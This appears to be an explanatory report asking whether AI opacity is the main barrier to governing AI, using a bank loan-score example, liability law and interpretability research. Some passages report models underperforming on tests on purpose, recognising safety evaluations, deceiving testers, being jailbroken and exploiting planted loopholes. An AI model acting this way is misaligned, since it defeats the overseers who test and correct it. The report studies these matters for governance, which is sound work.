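# Black-box opacity and the difficulty of governing AI: would interpretable systems be easier to govern?

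## What opacity, interpretability and governance mean

Banks, courts, employers and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score people, rank them and decide what they receive. Some of these systems consist of a page of rules. Others are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting thousands or billions of internal numbers. The people who build neural networks often cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output. A system is opaque when someone who needs to know how it reaches its outputs cannot find out. Many laws and policy papers treat opacity as the main reason AI is hard to govern, a view this report calls the opacity claim. If this claim is right, a system that a competent person can read from end to end should be much easier to govern than one that nobody can read.

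### A loan score and a neural network

Suppose a bank decides on small loans by adding up points. An applicant earns 2 points for each year in their current job, up to 10 points. Having missed no payments in the past 24 months earns 10 points, and having debt below a third of income earns 5. The bank approves anyone with 15 or more.

Someone with three years in the job, no missed payment and high debt scores 6 + 10 + 0 = 16, so the bank approves the loan. A person can also work out by hand every decision the score could produce. An applicant with a clean payment record has 10 points and needs 5 more, which either low debt or three years in the job will supply (counting whole years). An applicant who has missed a payment can reach 15 only with both low debt and at least five years in the job. An interpretable system is one whose full decision logic a competent person can read and follow. This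 score is an example, as are small decision trees and short sets of hand-written rules.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network instead. The bank collects 200 facts about each past borrower and records whether that person repaid. The network has two layers of 100 units each. Every unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 200 facts by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and a final unit combines the second layer's outputs into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance of repayment. The network therefore has 200 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 30,100 weights. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly until the estimates fit the past borrowers' repayment records well. The same applicant scores, say, 0.87, which is above the bank's cut-off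 of 0.80, so the bank approves the loan.

The bank can print all 30,100 weights, but people will learn almost nothing from the printout. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives three reasons. Developers choose the network's architecture and learning procedure, but not its weights. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the others. Deep networks also tend to form abstract representations that do not match individual weights, so there may be no single number that stands for "steady worker". A black-box system is one whose learned logic even experts cannot usefully inspect.

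Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A network that received only the score's three entries would have just 24 possible inputs (six levels of job tenure, two answers on payments, two on debt), so a clerk could write down its output for each.

### Opaque to whom, and why

Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in 2016, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) restates. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect itself or, at worst, to deceive. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is complexity beyond human grasp, where mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions has no counterpart in human reasoning.

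The loan score can be opaque because the bank keeps it secret, and also because applicants lack the skill to read it. If the bank withholds the points table, a refused applicant knows as little as if a network had made the decision. If the bank publishes the table only as a database script, most applicants still cannot read it. Publishing the table ends the secrecy, and a plain-language version lets applicants read it, but neither step does much to make the network's 30,100 weights understandable.

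COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a real case of secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the vendor's trade-secret protection did not prevent it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, also discuss opacity by choice and list the usual excuses for it: trade secrecy, and the fear that people will game a system they understand. They think that writers on AI often overstate technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a lot about even the most inscrutable model, including what kind of data it was trained on and its main design choices. That is true, but such disclosure has limits. Knowing what data went into the bank's network would help an auditor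 who suspects a skewed sample, but it would not give a refused applicant a reason for the refusal.

Opacity caused by too little skill is hard to separate from opacity caused by too much complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people with all the right training may still fail to follow a model in practice because it has too many weights and connections to go through.

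Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, in which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. A loan-risk system can be opaque to many people, who need to know different things about it. A bank teller needs to know which fields to fill in and which output to pass on. A developer needs to know the variables inside, and an auditor needs enough to check the system against discrimination and privacy law. The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused. Besold and Uckelman remark that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason for the refusal but, like a parent's "Because I said so", explains very little.

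Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision and whether they could find out. In the case of a bank that uses AI to decide on applications, opacity is shallow when the bank tells the applicant only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. It is standard when the bank's analysts do not know the reasons either, and deep when they could not possibly find out. Calling a system opaque is therefore incomplete without saying to whom it is opaque and whether that person could learn more by asking.

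### Five classes of system

People use the word "AI" for both hand-written rules for deciding benefits and chatbots, which makes general statements about AI's opacity hard to assess. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that governments use into five classes. It separates classes only where a technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do.

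In a hand-coded system, such as software that checks eligibility for public benefits, people write the decision rules. An inspector can trace an output back to the rules that produced it and compare those rules with the law. But thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand, and the text of a rule does not show how it will affect people in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may deny benefits to women on maternity leave.

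A glass-box system learns its rules from data, in a form that at least experts can inspect, such as a regression formula or a decision tree. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. An auditor can see which variables raise a score, but cannot tell from the formula whether the patterns in old records should be repeated. The bank's loan score is hand-coded if a credit officer picked the points and glass-box if a statistician derived them from past repayments, though the printed table would look the same.

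An inspector cannot read a black-box system directly and has to test its behaviour from outside, by feeding in cases and comparing the outputs. Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool learned from ten years of CVs and marked down those that mentioned women's colleges or sports, but it contained no single rule that an auditor could have removed. Still, organisations that use black-box systems have typically trained them in-house, so an inspector can ask for the training data and question the people who built the model.

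General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, often remove that option. An outside company trains the model on a broad task such as predicting the next word, and a bank or a city adapts it to its own use. An inspector can test the adapted product on its intended task. New York City did too little of this testing before its MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The inspector usually cannot examine the outside company's full training process. The inspector can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may not reflect what produced the output.

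Agentic systems work in several steps, calling other software and changing things as they go. An agentic loan system might request documents, query an employer's records and issue an offer before anyone at the bank looked at the case. An inspector who checked only finished outputs would be too late to stop the offer. Overseeing such a system therefore means monitoring it while it runs and being able to interrupt it.

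Agentic systems are a kind of general-purpose system, and general-purpose systems are a kind of black-box system, so only hand-coded and glass-box systems can be read directly. Scholars are often careless about which class they mean. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government. They found that 50 gave too little detail to classify the system under study, and that 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence allowed. They fault a 2019 article by Wirtz and colleagues, for example, for presenting opacity as a universal challenge of AI when the article's own table of applications includes rule-based systems.

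### Reading a model and explaining one

Explainability is the capacity to give a specified audience reasons for a system's outputs. The bank can explain the loan score by reading the calculation and giving it as the reason. An applicant with two years in the job, a clean payment record and high debt scores 14, and the bank can truthfully say that one more year in the job would bring approval.

To explain the network's estimate, the bank needs a second procedure. It might create thousands of slightly altered versions of the applicant's details, record the network's estimate for each and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula might indicate that high debt was the main cause of a refusal. This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the system has given its output, and it may not match what the system computed.

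Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an account can never be wholly faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and the bank could discard the original and keep the explanation. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases. Even when the two models give the same answers, they may reach them from different facts. Rudin's example is again COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can approximate a model that never uses it. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS does not use race, but ProPublica's model could not show that it does.

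A summary can leave things out and still be useful, so the argument from perfect fidelity is weaker than it seems. Besold and Uckelman ask only that a practical explanation be relevant to the asker's question, leave the asker better able to act and be close to the truth. By that standard, the problem with the ProPublica formula is that it may have been wrong on the one point its readers cared about, not that it was incomplete.

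Rudin uses "black box" for both secret and incomprehensible formulas, so COMPAS would count as one just for being secret. The narrower usage of Rystrøm and colleagues is more useful, because a court order can force the disclosure of a secret formula but cannot make 30,100 weights readable.

### What governing a system involves

Governing also involves several tasks. One is to set rules, for instance that lenders may not treat applicants worse because of their sex. Others are to detect breaches and to decide whether the bank, the software supplier or the loan officer is responsible for them. Governing also includes hearing challenges from refused applicants and correcting the system by altering it, restricting its use or switching it off. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Governability is how far the people responsible for a system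 can know it, interpret it, act on it and correct it.

These tasks call for different information. Anyone can see that the loan score has no line for sex, which rules out one kind of breach. The score may still turn down women more often, for example because a career break resets the years in the job. To check this, an auditor would need the bank's records of past decisions, as they would for the network. The points table also doesn't show who set the pass mark at 15 or who may reopen a refusal. Readability does make correction easier, because the bank can change a number in the table and work out the consequences on paper, whereas it would have to retrain the network and test it again. Much of what the five tasks require lies outside the model, in the rest of the system-in-use, which is the model together with the workflow, people, records and authority around it.

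Political theorists have made similar distinctions. Rost borrows an account of accountability in which an overseer must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Rost separately asks whether outside bodies can correct or halt a system, and whether the people it affects can challenge and override its decisions. Rost rates correction as adequate for sentencing tools such as COMPAS, because several jurisdictions have restricted, modified or withdrawn them, but rates accountability and the power to challenge as strained. Defendants cannot inspect the formula or contest its inputs, and they can dispute its use only through a general appeal. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and another might rate borderline cases differently. Secrecy causes part of the strain, and Rost expects that forced disclosure would relieve much of it. The rest is institutional,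 since current arrangements do not require anyone to audit the tools, even though they are simple enough to audit.

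## The argument that opacity is the main obstacle

If Rost is right about COMPAS, publishing its formula would remove only part of the difficulty of governing it. People who make the opacity claim usually have other systems in mind, above all the large language models that nobody can read even with full access to them. Their argument has three premises:

1. The people who oversee advanced AI cannot understand how it reaches its outputs.
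2. They need that understanding in order to set rules, detect breaches, decide who is responsible, hear challenges and correct the system.
3. The other obstacles to governing AI are smaller than this one or follow from it.

The argument depends on its third premise to support the strong claim that removing opacity would remove most of the difficulty of governing AI. Without that premise, it supports only the more modest claim that opacity is one serious obstacle among several.

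The two versions imply different spending. A government that believed the strong version would fund research into making models readable and expect the other problems to become manageable once the research succeeded. If the modest version is right, that research is still worth funding, but the government also needs inspectors, legal powers and good records, which a readable model would not supply.

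Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a prominent statement of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that many of the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) are "ultimately consequences of this opacity" and would be far easier to deal with if people could interpret the models. This is close to the strong version of the argument, although "many" allows for risks with other causes.

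### Models that nobody can read

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote it to do. For example, a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because someone wrote the code for tipping. In generative AI, as in the bank's network, the internal mechanisms emerge during training and nobody designs them. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

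Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model learned in training. In early work on language models, they found some single units in the network that stood for single concepts. But most units responded to many unrelated concepts, because a network can store more concepts than it has units by mixing them. A technique called a sparse autoencoder picks out combinations of units, known as features, that match concepts more cleanly. Anthropic used it to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

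Researchers have also traced how some features trigger others. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". When Amodei wrote the essay, researchers had found only a few of these pathways, by hand, and he expects there are millions.

Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that must explain their decisions, so support from other sources matters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) provide it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. They find that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The methods for looking inside models need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Engineers in mature safety-critical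 industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical threshold of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a general-purpose model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

This is good evidence that overseers don't understand general-purpose models, but it gives no reason to think they don't understand COMPAS or software that calculates benefits.

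### Opacity as a choice

Joshua Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody built the system for a purpose, and somebody judged it good enough to use. That judgement must rest on reasons, which outsiders can ask for and test. They can study the designers' goals and trade-offs, as well as the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If the people in charge have no good reasons, Kroll calls the result malpractice. Kroll also rejects complexity as an excuse, because the makers of complex aircraft systems still give strong guarantees of safety.

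In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, because good clothes go with a good income. People can see the flaw without tracing the model's arithmetic. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower can put on a suit just to apply for the loan, so a competent validation would reject the model.

The same reasoning applies to the bank's neural network. The bank chose the 200 facts, chose to predict repayment and set the cut-off at 0.80. It can try to defend those choices without interpreting any of the 30,100 weights. Kroll also doubts that explaining single decisions is the right remedy, because the reason for one refusal does not show whether the bank treats whole groups of applicants unfairly.

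General-purpose models are a harder case for Kroll, whose method starts from what a system is for. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, but they want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that these two aims only partly align. We can therefore infer much less about the model's behavior from its design goal than we can about the bank's network from the goal of predicting repayment.

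Studying outcomes also helps less, because people use one general-purpose model for so many purposes that testers cannot anticipate all the ways it might fail. Researchers have bypassed safeguards just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The comparison with aircraft also fails for now, because developers of general-purpose models cannot yet give similar guarantees.

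Someone who shares Kroll's view could answer that several AI companies now publish at least parts of the documents that set out how their models should behave, which gives overseers something to test against. They could add that a company that cannot say what its model is fit for still chooses whether to release it. Both points are fair, but blaming a company for releasing a model that nobody understands does not help anyone understand it.

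Kroll's argument is stronger where someone could make a system understandable but prefers not to. Cofone and Strandburg explain that preference as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort and choices it cannot observe. Here the public is the principal and the bank or agency is the agent. If the bank has saved money by using a crude score, disclosure exposes it to lawsuits, bad publicity and the expense of building a better one. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so the bank has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure. It may even choose a technically opaque model when a readable one would do nearly as well, because the opacity gives it an excuse not to disclose.

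One supposed danger of disclosure is gaming, where applicants make themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure seriously increases this risk only under four conditions. The score must be an imperfect measure of what the decision-maker wants to know. Applicants must be able to change a characteristic the score relies on, and to do so easily enough to make it worthwhile. The change must also improve the score without making the applicant more deserving.

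Suppose the bank published its loan score. An applicant who moved some debt into a relative's name for a month would meet all four conditions. An applicant who paid off the debt or stayed in the same job for another year would not be gaming the score, and nobody can undo a missed payment. The bank therefore has a reason to check where the debt went, but little reason to keep the whole table secret.

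Cofone and Strandburg also propose a way to test claims that a system must be kept secret. Disclosing error rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people game a score, so a regulator can ask for them first. If the system makes far more mistakes about one group than another, or far more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. The test works for both uninterpretable neural networks and simple points-based scores.

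Frontier AI systems are opaque partly because they are hard to understand and partly because information about them is deliberately kept secret. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused an output, and that governments and companies also maintain opacity on purpose because they compete on speed and treat disclosure as a security risk. A breakthrough in interpretability would deal with the technical difficulty, but outsiders would still need permission to examine the systems.

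### What overseers need to understand

The case for seeing inside a model is strongest for detecting breaches. A model that could deceive its testers would behave well in tests. Amodei compares testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, pose a similar problem. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

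Amodei adds that opacity also hides the evidence that would settle how dangerous the models are. Outside artificial experiments, nobody had caught a model planning to deceive or seize power as of April 2025. The debate therefore relied on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable, which made it hard to gather support for any action.

Anthropic has tested whether interpretability can help detect flaws in a model. One team deliberately planted a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. Amodei does not say whether they would have failed without the tools, so the exercise shows that interpretability can help overseers, but not that they need it. Still, there is reason to worry that behavioral tests alone will miss flaws. Bengio and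 colleagues report that models in some experiments did worse on tests than they could have, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Hearing challenges requires a different kind of understanding, because the people affected by the system are the ones who need it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, meaning the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in a way people can understand. A correct refusal looks as arbitrary as a mistaken one to an applicant who cannot find out why the bank refused them, and it makes little difference to the applicant whether the bank is hiding the reason or does not know it.

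Abiri argues that where explaining each decision is not feasible, an institution can instead publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and offer a predictable way to have a case reviewed. The letters are the weak point because, if a neural network made the decision, the reasons have to come from a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the network computed. A review avoids this problem if a person decides the case afresh.

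Correcting a system can require even less understanding. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing anything about a system's internal architecture. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on correction because it can recall medical devices and require changes to them. Rost gives the lowest rating to the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, because it depends on companies' cooperation and lacks the legal power to block a release.

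Still, whoever orders a shutdown needs evidence that something is wrong, and outside checks such as tests and audits can supply some of it. A shutdown also disables the whole model. Amodei hopes that developers will be able to scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, much as doctors do with patients. Removing one fault this way while keeping the rest of the model depends on seeing inside it.

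### Proving that a machine caused harm

Deciding who is responsible often falls to a court, and there opacity becomes a problem of proof. Suppose a delivery drone comes down on a pedestrian. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe three legal routes to compensation:

- Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian must prove that somebody caused the injury through negligence or on purpose. In a negligence case this means identifying the standard of care and showing that the manufacturer or operator fell below it.
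- Under product liability, negligence does not matter, but the pedestrian must prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the injury.
- Under strict liability, the pedestrian need only show that the injury came from a risk for which the operator is answerable.

If the drone followed hand-written rules, an expert could look for the rule that made it descend. With a learned system, the expert may have to show that some other design would have avoided the accident. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think this burden can be impossible for a victim to meet. They studied cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, and asked what an expert would face even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. They conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

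They treat opacity as only one of four features that contribute to the difficulty. Another is that these systems learn correlations instead of causes, so a vision system may fail to recognise an object in unfamiliar light or against a new background. The remaining two are unpredictability and learning that continues while the system is in use. If a drone's controller changed itself every night, the pedestrian would still need a record of the version that was flying that day, even if the controller were perfectly readable. There may also be many possible defendants, from the people who labelled the training data to the company that flew the drone.

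The European Union has dealt with the problem by changing the rules of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a legal commentary, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant must hand over the relevant evidence it holds. If it does not, the court presumes the product was defective.

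Disclosure alone would not help a pedestrian whose expert could not understand the files, so the directive also eases the burden of proof. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

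The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, confirms that the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. ActuIA's French news report *Agents IA* (2026) shows that this deadline still stood in late October. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

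The directive shifts much of the burden of a drone's opacity from the injured person to the manufacturer, who chose the design. The drone is no easier to interpret, but a court can award compensation without anyone understanding how the drone reached its decision. This counts against the premise that overseers always need that understanding.

The remedy is narrow, however. ActuIA stresses that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive therefore doesn't help an applicant whom the bank's network wrongly refuses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash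 over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules in October 2026.

### Obstacles that would remain

The strong version of the opacity claim assumes that other obstacles are smaller or result from opacity. Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, market failures, and institutions that are slow or badly coordinated. Unexplained outputs are among the gaps in understanding. Bengio and colleagues write that even if science closed those gaps, developers would still know critical things that policymakers do not.

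A company that could interpret its model perfectly could still keep secret what data it had used, what safety problems had come up during development and how the model had done on internal tests. It would also still face pressure from rivals to release early.

Even if AI systems were interpretable, legislators would need years to pass laws about products that improve from month to month. Some current rules, for example, depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss capable models, whether or not anyone can read their weights.

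A defender of the strong version can reply that some of these obstacles result from opacity. Companies underinvest in safety partly because harms are hard to trace back to them, and better tracing would make them pay for those harms. Clear evidence of danger might also lead legislators to act sooner. This reply is partly convincing, but it does not address competition.

Amodei thinks it is too early to make companies scan their models, because it is not clear what a law should require. The essay instead recommends making companies disclose their safety practices and restricting chip exports to China. The export restrictions are partly meant to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two. They could use some of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Amodei expects that without this lead, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially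 impossible. On this account, competition helps to keep models opaque, and it would be a serious obstacle to governing AI even if it did not.

Authority is another obstacle that making AI systems readable would not remove. Abiri lists two legitimacy problems besides opacity: private companies exercise public power that nobody gave them, and governments automate decisions in ways that weaken participation and review. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that works much like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on what the company may remove. Abiri grants that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary. But neither these procedures nor publishing all of Meta's ranking software would justify the company having so much control over public speech.

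### Six kinds of opacity

One way to rescue the strong version is to define "opacity" broadly enough to include the other obstacles. Rost's study of six governance arrangements shows how broad the term can be. It distinguishes six kinds of opacity and examines whether disclosure would remove each one.

| Kind | What keeps overseers from knowing | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
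| Proprietary | The owner withholds information that experts could understand | COMPAS | Yes |
| Complexity | There is more to review than the overseer can manage | The FDA, which has authorised over 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications, with little democratic control | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to verify what matters | Proposals to inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material | No |
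| Adversarial | The system detects tests and behaves differently in them | Frontier models under evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | A company writes, applies and interprets the rules for its own systems | Voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies | No |

The FDA can review any single device it regulates, but it has lost about 15% of its staff while submissions keep rising. If it reviews the riskiest devices first, others go without review. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas testing an AI model can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. On adversarial opacity, Rost cites evidence that frontier models can recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy.

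Rost draws the main dividing line just before adversarial opacity, because with the earlier kinds the thing being inspected does not react to inspection. Epistemic opacity fits this scheme awkwardly, because Rost groups it with the kinds that better institutions can reduce but also says that no institutional reform will make AI capabilities countable.

Disclosure is also a different remedy from interpretability, and the difference matters most for adversarial opacity, where the case for interpretability is strongest. Disclosing a model's weights does not help if nobody can interpret them. If evaluators could interpret them, they could check what the model would do outside a test, even if it behaved well during the test.

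Interpretability would not address self-referential opacity. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers saw as a weakening, no external body could object or demand a justification. A perfect understanding of the company's models would not have created such a body.

Only the epistemic and adversarial kinds of opacity have much to do with being unable to read what a model has learned. The others come from secrecy, too few reviewers, delegated standards and the lack of an outside regulator. If all of these count as opacity, opacity is almost by definition the main obstacle to governing AI, but the claim no longer gives much reason to prefer interpretable models.

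Rost's ratings also allow a rough check on the strong version of the argument. Rost rates each arrangement on six criteria, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct the system. American sentencing tools are "strained" or "failing" on three criteria, the FDA on one, the AI Act on three, the UK AI Security Institute on four and the companies' voluntary commitments on all six. If unreadable models were the main source of trouble, sentencing tools should be the easiest to govern, because their formulas are simple. But the FDA does better with more sophisticated technology, which Rost attributes to the agency's legal powers and decades of experience.

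But the sample is small, and its most capable models also have the weakest institutions around them. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of capability from that of institutions, and that ranking the arrangements by how mature their institutions are would fit the results about as well as ranking them by how capable the AI is.

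## Governing a system without seeing inside it

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can compensate a pedestrian injured by a falling drone even if nobody can say why it fell. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) think that much of AI governance could work similarly. They agree that looking inside a model can produce useful evidence about its safety. They define the open-box fallacy as the further demand that this evidence decide whether anyone may use the model.

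A UK House of Lords committee came close to making that demand in a 2018 report, quoted in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019). The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. It added that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks.

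### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Konrad and colleagues argue that people don't need to understand how a system works if they can check its outputs independently. For example, an opaque model might write a mathematical proof in a formal language, so that a small program called a proof checker can test each step against the rules of logic. If every step passes, the theorem holds, however the model produced the proof.

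Few decisions about people can be checked that decisively. A hospital can test software that reads scans by waiting to see which patients have the disease, but this gives an error rate, not a proof. For parole, hiring and credit, Konrad and colleagues rely mostly on institutional checks such as reasons, records and appeals. The argument is weaker there, because nobody can observe how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

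A readable system may still be unfit for use. Konrad and colleagues cite research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a model with only two features. Suppose a court replaced COMPAS with a two-feature formula and published it. The formula could stay wrong for years, even though anyone could read it, if nobody compared its predictions with what defendants later did, defendants could not dispute the data, and no official could withdraw the formula.

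Konrad and colleagues also want regulators to authorise particular uses of a model instead of the model in general, because a model that does well on one task may do badly on another that looks similar. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' productivity and the quality of their work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't.

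### Scoring a deployment

To make these conditions measurable, Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage. An assessor gives a deployment a 1 or a 0 on each of six components, depending on whether the component is present and well enough documented. Here is how the bank's neural network might score if the bank had launched it without much thought about what came next:

| Component | Question | The bank's network | Score |
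|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the authorised use? | 98% of cases are small personal loans, as authorised | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Repayment records show which borrowers repaid | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Does anyone look for failures after launch? | Nobody has compared estimates with repayments since launch | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The bank's head of lending | 1 |
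| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Applicants get reasons, and a loan officer rehears refusals within 14 days | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawing the system? | None | 0 |

The result is the lowest of the six scores v₁ to v₆. Here, min(v₁, …, v₆) = min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) = 0, so the bank may not use the network. An equally weighted average would be 4/6, or about 0.67, which could look like a pass. Konrad and colleagues allow assessors to publish an average only alongside the six separate scores, because strong documentation of who is responsible does not reveal that a model has started to fail.

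The bank could fix both zeros without examining any of the 30,100 weights. It could compare estimates with repayments every quarter and require the head of lending to suspend the network if defaults ran two percentage points above the estimates for two quarters. All six scores would then be 1, so a regulator could consider authorising the network but would not have to. The readable loan score, with no monitoring and no trigger for withdrawal, would get the same 0 as the network did.

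The example also shows some weaknesses in the measure. Repayment records exist only for people whose loans the bank approved. If the network wrongly refuses a whole group of good borrowers, no record will show the mistake, so a strict assessor might give verifier strength a 0. Domain coverage is a fraction, and Konrad and colleagues do not say how high it must be to count as a 1. Six 1s would show that the checks exist, but not that they catch much.

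Konrad and colleagues also rate five existing areas of regulation on the same components, this time as high, medium or low. Medicine does well on independent checks, partly because the FDA asks whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Medicine and credit are both low on monitoring, employment is low on revocation, and autonomous vehicles are low on appeals for people such as pedestrians. Criminal justice is low on four of the six components. If a low rating counted as a 0, none of the five areas would qualify for authorisation under the measure, which would be a drastic result for ratings that Konrad and colleagues call illustrative. The ratings of individual components seem more useful for finding what a regulator should fix next.

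### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues support their argument with a figure from a medical experiment. They describe it in their abstract as a 53-percentage-point gap "between internal representations and output correction", but the experiment measured something else.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to separate the hazardous cases from the harmless ones. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 98.2%. The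 53-point gap is the difference between 98.2 and 45.1.

The figure compares two different measures: how well a probe ranks pairs of cases, and how many hazards the model mentioned. Neither measures correction. The gap also depends heavily on how the researchers identified warnings in the model's answers. Their keyword search counted "call your doctor" as a warning but missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search showed that Qwen had flagged 105 of the 144 hazards, which reduced the gap to 25 points.

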